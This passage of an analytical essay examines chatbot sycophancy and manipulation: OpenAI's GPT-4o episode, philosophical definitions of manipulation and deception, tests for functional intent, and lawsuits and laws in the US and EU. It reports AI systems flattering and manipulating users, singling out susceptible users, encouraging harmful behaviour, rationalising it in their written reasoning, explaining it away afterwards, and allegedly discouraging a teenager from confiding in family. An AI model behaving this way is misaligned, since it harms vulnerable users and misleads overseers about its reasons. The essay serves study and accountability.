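After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. That version was better at mathematics and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. It remained the default for months. Even if nobody had intended the flattery, the company now knew about it and accepted it to keep the gains. The danger was also not entirely new to its staff. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said of the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back that some harm "was not only foreseeable,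 it was foreseen".

HH can't explain all of Micky Small's experience, because ChatGPT kept her waiting for a soulmate for about a month after OpenAI withdrew HH. The older version may have contributed, but nobody has tested that.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help, because people often come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But Carroll and colleagues had warned that rewarding long-term results gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. For example, it might make someone dependent over a hundred replies, which it couldn't do in one. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding results over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, though they thought their training method was too unstable to settle the matter.

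The commercial pressure continued after OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Some people remained devoted to the older GPT-4o. According to Fortune (2026), about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day shortly before its retirement.

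*CogManip* (2026) shows that a model given a goal can manipulate users without being told to. It compares models told to respect users' autonomy with models told to achieve a result, such as steering the user towards an option or prolonging the conversation. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 relied more on covert emotional tactics when it was given such a goal. An operator who writes "keep the user talking" may not have thought about how a chatbot would do that.

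### What makes influence manipulative?

The most widely used account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion and coercion happen in the open, but manipulation is hidden, and people who discover it feel "played". Critics have attacked both the requirement that the influence be intentional and the requirement that it be hidden.

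If manipulation requires intent, accidental influence doesn't count. A very tall man may intimidate people without meaning to, and nobody would say that he manipulates them. For the philosopher Marcia Baron, a manipulator only needs to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. Her standard better fits a company that wants people to return every day and doesn't look closely at why they do.

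Both versions still need a person with an aim, but the chatbot in the example with 1,000 users singled people out without anyone at the company knowing. Calling it manipulative is useful because a system that finds the people it can influence needs different tests and repairs from one that fails at random. Someone who insists on intent could reply that the chatbot is a dangerous product, like a car with bad brakes, and that the word adds nothing, but brake failures don't depend on how forgiving the driver is likely to be.

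Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues against the requirement that manipulation be hidden. His *(Online) Manipulation* discusses a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. The father hides nothing and isn't trying to, whereas Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to influence someone covertly.

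Klenk also points out that on this account, influence stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether the victim is wronged then depends on how alert they are, which suggests that governments should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. The objection matters for chatbots because labeling them as AI may do little to protect users. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that long conversations can harm people even when they know they are talking to an AI, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen their trust.

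Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. On this view, a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulative. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024), he replaces "careless" with "indifferent", since many manipulators plan very carefully, and no longer requires a human intention. A web page that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping people subscribed, whatever its designers intended.

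This account suits chatbots trained on approval, but under it most advertising would also be manipulative, and so would parents who distract a toddler. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation isn't always wrong. Calling a chatbot manipulative then no longer condemns it, so a critic has to show separately what was wrong with the influence. The account is also hard to apply when a company rewards several things at once. OpenAI's training rewards correct answers as well as popular ones, so a given reply may be partly explained by the reasons it offers. Klenk acknowledges that he hasn't yet found a way to avoid classing too many AI systems as manipulative.

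*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that how manipulation is defined matters in practice, because engineers will design systems to meet the definition. They will add labels and explanations if manipulation is defined as necessarily hidden, but will have to change what training rewards if it is defined as indifference to reasons.

Some writers think that machines can manipulate or deceive in their own right. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) considers whether people who say this are speaking loosely and mean that the designers do. That reading doesn't fit cases where no designer chose the effect. *AI Deception* (2023) proposes that a system behaves deceptively if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, even if false belief isn't its goal.

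*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges more caution. It argues that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while misleading someone else, and that researchers should avoid calling a system deceptive where they can't show this. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a way to show it from behaviour. A program is deceptive if it leads someone to accept a falsehood but doesn't operate as though the falsehood were true. A booking assistant that told a traveller the booking had succeeded while it kept retrying would meet this definition.

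### Testing for functional intent

We ascribe functional intent to a system when an effect on the user helps explain why the system acts as it does. The system need not be conscious. Hal Ashton, who has adapted ideas from criminal law to algorithms, suggests four conditions for saying that a system intended a result. The system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action would cause it, and benefited from it.

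*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns the idea into a test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow without her. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still light the fire if her car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

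In one test, researchers instructed GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

Applying the test to a chatbot that criticises a lonely woman's friends is an inference, but a fairly direct one. If the chatbot stops criticising them once her approval is guaranteed, its functional intent was to win her approval. If the criticism worked by making her trust her friends less, the test counts her distrust as intended too, because it was a means to that approval. But if she lost the friendships only as a by-product, the loss was not functionally intended, as in the example of Alice's car. A chatbot can therefore do serious harm without any functional intent to harm, and the company's responsibility for by-products needs a separate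 argument.

Researchers can vary whether a model is rewarded in training for its effect on users. They could start with two copies of the same model, then train one on its own users' thumbs-up and the other on ratings from people who only read the conversations. If only the first copy learned to single out susceptible users, the incentive would be the likely cause. If both did, the behaviour may have come from text the models had imitated, or from something that both kinds of rater like.

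Researchers can also test a finished model by arranging conversations in which the user's approval is already certain or can't be given. If the model changes its behaviour, it is responding to the user's approval, but if it doesn't, it may be acting out of habit. Ward and colleagues describe a program trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored it and carried on to the end. The reward for getting the coin had shaped the program's behaviour, but the program wasn't trying to get the coin. A chatbot could likewise go on flattering people whose approval no longer matters, so this test can't show that the incentive in training was harmless.

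*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that incentives stated only in the prompt had no detectable effect on how much models manipulated, so describing an incentive to a model is a poor substitute for changing its actual incentives. The models that manipulated most on one task also did not reliably manipulate most on another, so researchers would need to repeat the test in each setting that matters.

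Changing the prompt can also change more than the experimenter intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The extra sentence probably revealed what the instructions were for, or triggered GPT-4's safety training. A naive reading of the test would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Researchers can guard against this mistake by guaranteeing the outcome in several different ways.

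### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning included the sentence "this user will be pleased if I agree", it would look like evidence that the model intended to manipulate the user.

Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained models a private space to reason in. Its written reasoning almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour as good for the user's wellbeing. The reasoning often included a willingness to manipulate people, supposedly for their own good, and only rarely an openly harmful motive. The researchers had rewarded only the model's replies during training, without using written reasoning, and that was enough to distort its reasoning. They compare this with the way people invent reasons for what they already want to do, and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model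 produced its reply.

Reasoning that sounds kind is therefore weak evidence that a reply wasn't manipulative. This probably applies at least as strongly to models that companies train with the reasoning included, because rewarding the final answer also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Reasoning that suggests manipulation is more useful, but mainly as a lead to investigate. Researchers can delete or change the suspicious sentence and let the model continue. If the reply stays the same, the sentence probably had little effect on it.

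### One reply, judged by each account

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to put his redundancy pay into a friend's restaurant. He writes that his wife objects and that only the chatbot believes in him. It replies that he has always seen what others miss and that his wife's fear is no reason to stop. He gives the reply a thumbs-up and transfers the money. Another man describes the same investment but mentions that he is seeing his accountant on Friday, and the chatbot gives him a list of risks. The company trained the chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings and has never seen either conversation.

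| What manipulation requires | Did the chatbot or its maker manipulate the first man? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who intended the influence | No | Records of what the company wanted |
| A person with an aim who was reckless about the means | Possibly | Whether the company knew about such replies and did nothing |
| Influence that is both hidden and intended | It was hidden, but nobody intended it | Whether he could easily have found out why he got that answer |
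| Indifference to whether the method reveals reasons | Probably | Whether training also rewarded sound advice in such cases |
| Functional intent to win his approval | Unclear | Whether the reply changes when approval no longer pays |

The first man's transcript shows very little on its own. The best evidence is the second man's conversation, which the first man will never see. Comparing the two suggests that the chatbot's advice depended on how isolated each man seemed, but two conversations could differ by chance, so a researcher would want thousands. Whether the restaurant succeeds doesn't affect any of the answers. Even if the first man gets lucky and it makes him rich, the reply gave him no good reason to invest.

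These accounts are useful for different purposes. Functional intent is the best guide to what the system is doing, because researchers can test it and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives. What the company knew is a better guide to blame. Klenk's account is most useful as a standard for designers, who can ask whether a chatbot could earn any given reward without giving people reasons.

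### Recruiters who knew they were lying

When David Molko asked the strangers at the bus stop whether they had a religious connection, they knew the true answer was yes. Several conclusions from the brainwashing debate depend on someone having known the truth, or on recruiters having treated their guests alike. Those conclusions don't transfer easily to chatbots, though this comparison is an inference.

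Robbins's distinction between lying to converts and destroying their free will is still useful, but a false statement in a chat log doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive the user. Investigators have to look at what the company rewarded, what its testers told it, and what it did next.

Averages are even less informative about chatbots than about the workshops Eileen Barker studied, where the guests all heard much the same lectures. A chatbot can give candid answers to 98 per cent of its users and put pressure on only the other 2 per cent, so researchers would need to find those few users and examine the responses they received.

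Repeated behavior is also weaker evidence of intent in a chatbot than in human recruiters. Recruiters hid the Church's name from both Molko and Tracy Leal, which suggests a policy. If a chatbot tells thousands of people that they are misunderstood geniuses, that shows only that they were all using the same model, since training can produce this pattern without anyone planning it.

A lawyer could question a recruiter under oath about why he had lied. If someone asks a chatbot why it flattered a user, it only generates another reply, and Williams and colleagues found that their models reliably explained away harmful answers when asked about them. But researchers can run the same chatbot conversation a thousand times with one sentence changed, which nobody could have done with the recruiters at the bus stop.

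## Legal responsibility for manipulation without proof of intent

Fraud law applies well to the recruiters who met David Molko at the bus stop, because they had a religious connection and denied it. It rarely fits a chatbot's flattery, because the claimant has to show that someone knew the truth and wanted the victim to rely on a falsehood, and a company that trained its chatbot on users' approval may employ no such person. But people are often legally responsible for harm they didn't intend, as when a distracted driver hits a cyclist and has to pay for the injury.

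The table outlines the main American claims, whose details vary from state to state.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Must anyone have intended it? | Is a theory of mind control needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Someone knowingly lied to make the claimant rely on the lie, and the claimant did so and lost by it | Yes | Only if the claimant learned the truth before acting, as Molko did |
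| Undue influence | Unfair pressure or abuse of trust produced a gift or contract | Not always | No |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable injury | No | No |
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused the injury | No | No |
| Failure to warn | The company did not mention a risk it knew of or should have known of, and a warning would have prevented the injury | No | No |
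| Unfair or deceptive practice | The company was likely to mislead reasonable customers, or did them substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid | Usually not | No |

### A gift to a convent

An English case from 1887, *Allcard v Skinner*, shows that undue influence does not require bad intent. Mary Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave the mother superior about £7,000. The sisterhood's rules barred her from seeking outside advice without permission. She left in 1879 and sued six years later for what remained of the money. The judges thought the mother superior had acted honestly, but they would still have let Allcard undo the gift if she had sued sooner.

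Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts look at the relationship and the transaction. When someone makes a large gift to a person with great influence over them, the recipient may have to show that the giver decided freely, usually after independent advice. The giver doesn't have to prove what happened in their own mind.

California's courts also look at how the pressure was applied. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher had been arrested and had not slept for about 40 hours when two school officials came to his flat and urged him to resign at once. The court listed signs of excessive pressure, including an unusual time or place, several persuaders against one person, and a claim that there was no time to consult anyone. Witnesses can describe all of these signs, but they cannot observe a broken will.

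Applying the doctrine to chatbots is an inference, and the doctrine's main limit here is its remedy. A lonely user might recover the money he spent on virtual gifts for a companion bot. But if a chatbot persuades a man to put his redundancy pay into a friend's restaurant, the chatbot's maker has no money to return. The doctrine also doesn't compensate anyone for an illness, so people who say a chatbot harmed them mostly rely on negligence and product liability.

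### A safer version of the same chatbot

In a negligence case, the jury considers what a careful company would have done, so OpenAI's admission that it did not test its April 2025 update for sycophancy before release would help a claimant.

A claim of defective design concerns the product rather than how careful the company was. The claimant often has to show that the company could have built a safer version. She then has to compare what happened with what would have happened if she had used that version, rather than no chatbot at all. OpenAI has released versions of its chatbot that flatter users less, which suggests that such a design was feasible. Federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they may admit it to show feasibility if the company disputes that.

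A failure-to-warn claim is weaker when it concerns flattery, because a company could cite Cheng and colleagues' experiments to argue that labelling the replies as AI would have made no difference.

### What the lawsuits say

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, in 2024 after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. Courthouse News lists wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices among her claims. Her case relied heavily on the app's design. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) described chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

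In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in developing the technology, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

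Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a California court for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages about self-harm, which is a stronger allegation of knowledge than a claim that the company should have known of the danger from news reports. They also alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as writing, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

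OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. In its answer to the suit, the company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

The state of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to imitate human conversation, and that a memory of earlier chats, switched on by default, drew people further in. It also alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and useful for managing health, without mentioning in those advertisements that it makes mistakes. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists the legal grounds as unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. A fraud claim is more plausible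 here than in a complaint about flattery, because people at the company chose the words of its advertisements.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

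Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and failed to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want product changes, penalties and damages. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents.

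OpenAI replied that it already has safeguards for teenagers, who spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is compatible with serious overuse by a few. If 2 per cent of teenagers spent five hours a day and the rest spent nine minutes, the average would be 14.8 minutes.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The subpoenas could produce the internal records that outsiders need to show what a company knew, but they are not findings that either company broke the law.

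### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit with failed claims that an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons had led people to suicide. In its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company said courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she found that the company could defend its users' right to receive that output.

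Her ruling left the question open, though headlines often suggested otherwise. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises it. The critics have a good point about users, since a government that banned chatbots from discussing socialism would plainly restrict what people could read. But it doesn't follow that every way of training or selling a chatbot is protected.

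In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law restricting algorithmic feeds for children, and told social media companies that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. A reward for keeping users in conversation resembles such an algorithm, though a chatbot also produces the words. Claims about missing age checks or untested rewards should therefore be more likely to survive a free-speech defense than claims that a chatbot expressed a bad idea. Courts made much the same distinction in Molko's case, when they let him sue over the recruiters' lie but protected the Church's warnings of divine punishment.

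Judges may soon have to say more about legal responsibility in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Families and victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing the company over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. One victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

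### Causation is still hard to prove

None of these claims requires expert testimony that a user lost his free will, so they avoid the problem that kept Margaret Singer's theory out of court. A claimant who wants damages for an illness still has to prove that the chatbot caused or worsened it. No known ruling addresses what experts may tell a jury about causation, but their testimony will have to meet the usual tests of reliability.

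Florida's complaint shows how easily a lawyer can overstate the evidence. It cites the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial, but that link doesn't show which came first. It also cites a study in which people who used AI to identify a medical problem were wrong about as often as people who relied on themselves. That result is a good reason to object to advertisements for ChatGPT as a health adviser, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone's diagnosis worse.

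Causation is easier to prove when the harm follows from a specific false statement. The complaint describes Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him it was safe to combine two substances. A jury can compare that reply with what a pharmacist would have told him, but it has no similar comparison for a man whose beliefs changed over six months.

A plaintiff's existing illness complicates a claim but doesn't defeat it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. Under a long-standing rule, a victim's unusual fragility doesn't free the defendant from liability. But the defendant generally pays only for the harm it added, so the court would need to estimate how ill the man would have become without ChatGPT. His chat log could help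 with that estimate, but neither it nor the relative risk for a whole population could settle it.

State consumer protection suits largely avoid this difficulty. A state can seek penalties and a court order by showing that OpenAI's advertising was likely to mislead reasonable people, without proving that a particular conversation made a particular person ill. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed the suit, makes the underlying point that "No law has an AI exemption." But a finding that OpenAI misled the public about safety would not show that ChatGPT had manipulated anyone.

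### Intent in Texas and conduct in California

Two state laws that took effect in January 2026 take opposite approaches. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. If a chatbot learned to encourage self-harm because some users rewarded it, the ban probably would not apply unless someone at the company had intended that result.

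California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. An operator that ignores these duties breaks the law whatever it intended.

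Such rules are easy to check and don't require a judge to decide whose beliefs are authentic. But a company can follow all of them and still sell a chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions. People who sue under the California law must also show that the violation injured them, so they still have to prove causation.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act

The European Union bans some forms of manipulation on the basis of their effects. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers companies that put an AI system on the market and those that use one in their business. *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets each phrase, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle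 the meaning.

For the ban to apply, the system must use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for anyone to notice. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the Commission thinks the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". One of its examples is a system that learned manipulative techniques because they won approval during training. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken suitable precautions. A court might find the Commission's reading of "purposefully" strained, so companies can't be certain how far the ban extends.

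The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The Commission accepts that the objective may belong to the system itself, an idea close to functional intent. But the regulator doesn't need to prove an objective if the technique has that effect. In the Commission's example, a wellness chatbot pushes vulnerable users to exercise excessively until one has a heart attack. Its maker could break the law without intending this if it had not taken proper steps to prevent it.

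*Material distortion* means more than a small nudge, but it only has to be likely. Regulators normally consider the technique's effect on an average member of the group it reaches. With that test, they could overlook a chatbot that answers 98 per cent of users candidly and pressures the rest. The Commission therefore allows them to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised or affects vulnerable people.

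The distortion must also work by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires some understanding of the options, the risks and how the system may affect one's behaviour. Few users know that a chatbot's training rewarded agreement, so many decisions could count as uninformed under a strict reading, although the words "appreciably impairing" should exclude most of them.

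Finally, the decision must cause *significant harm*, or be reasonably likely to. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the victims are. The Commission mentions companion apps that make people emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. It excludes harm from outside causes that the company could not reasonably have foreseen, such as depression brought on by events in the user's life.

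The case of the man who invested his redundancy pay shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions. The chatbot told him that his wife's fear was no reason to stop, which could count as a manipulative technique. A regulator would still have to show that the reply seriously impaired his judgement, that he would otherwise have kept the money, and that a significant loss was likely.

EU legislators amended Article 5 in July 2026. The new regulation added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the prohibitions came amid investigations into AI-generated sexualised images and can apply to providers that lack "reasonable and adequate safety measures".

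Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun, and no fine for manipulating users has come to light. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized", because each member state has its own authorities. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Act's first enforcement test as one concerning incidents at AI labs.

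### Would such rules ban ordinary persuasion?

A rule based on effects might cover much harmless influence. Advertisers and campaigners also lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, often by appealing to emotion. Catherine Grady raised much the same objection in 1987, when she said that schools and Weight Watchers also used the techniques on Singer's list. Companies unsure what the law allows may also make their chatbots refuse to discuss religion, politics or grief.

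The Commission says that changing someone's decision is never enough to violate the ban, because all the ban's conditions must be met at once. It also says that regulators should interpret the ban narrowly and that advertising isn't manipulative in itself. In its view, persuasion is open about its aims and gives people accurate information, while manipulation usually works covertly and exploits their weaknesses. A chatbot that changes a voter's mind with sound evidence should therefore fall outside the ban.

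The distinction between persuasion and manipulation works well in clear cases, but parts of it are weak. The Commission writes that persuasion aligns "interests and benefits for both parties", yet an honest appeal for famine relief is persuasion and leaves the donor poorer. Manipulation can also be open, as when a father makes his daughter feel guilty until she cancels a trip.

Regulators could identify a chatbot's technique before looking at its effect on the user, for instance by rerunning a conversation and checking whether the chatbot puts more pressure on users who say they are lonely. They could then ask separately whether the technique impaired anyone's decision and did serious harm. If they started from a user's strange new belief instead, they would repeat the circular reasoning of the brainwashing debate.
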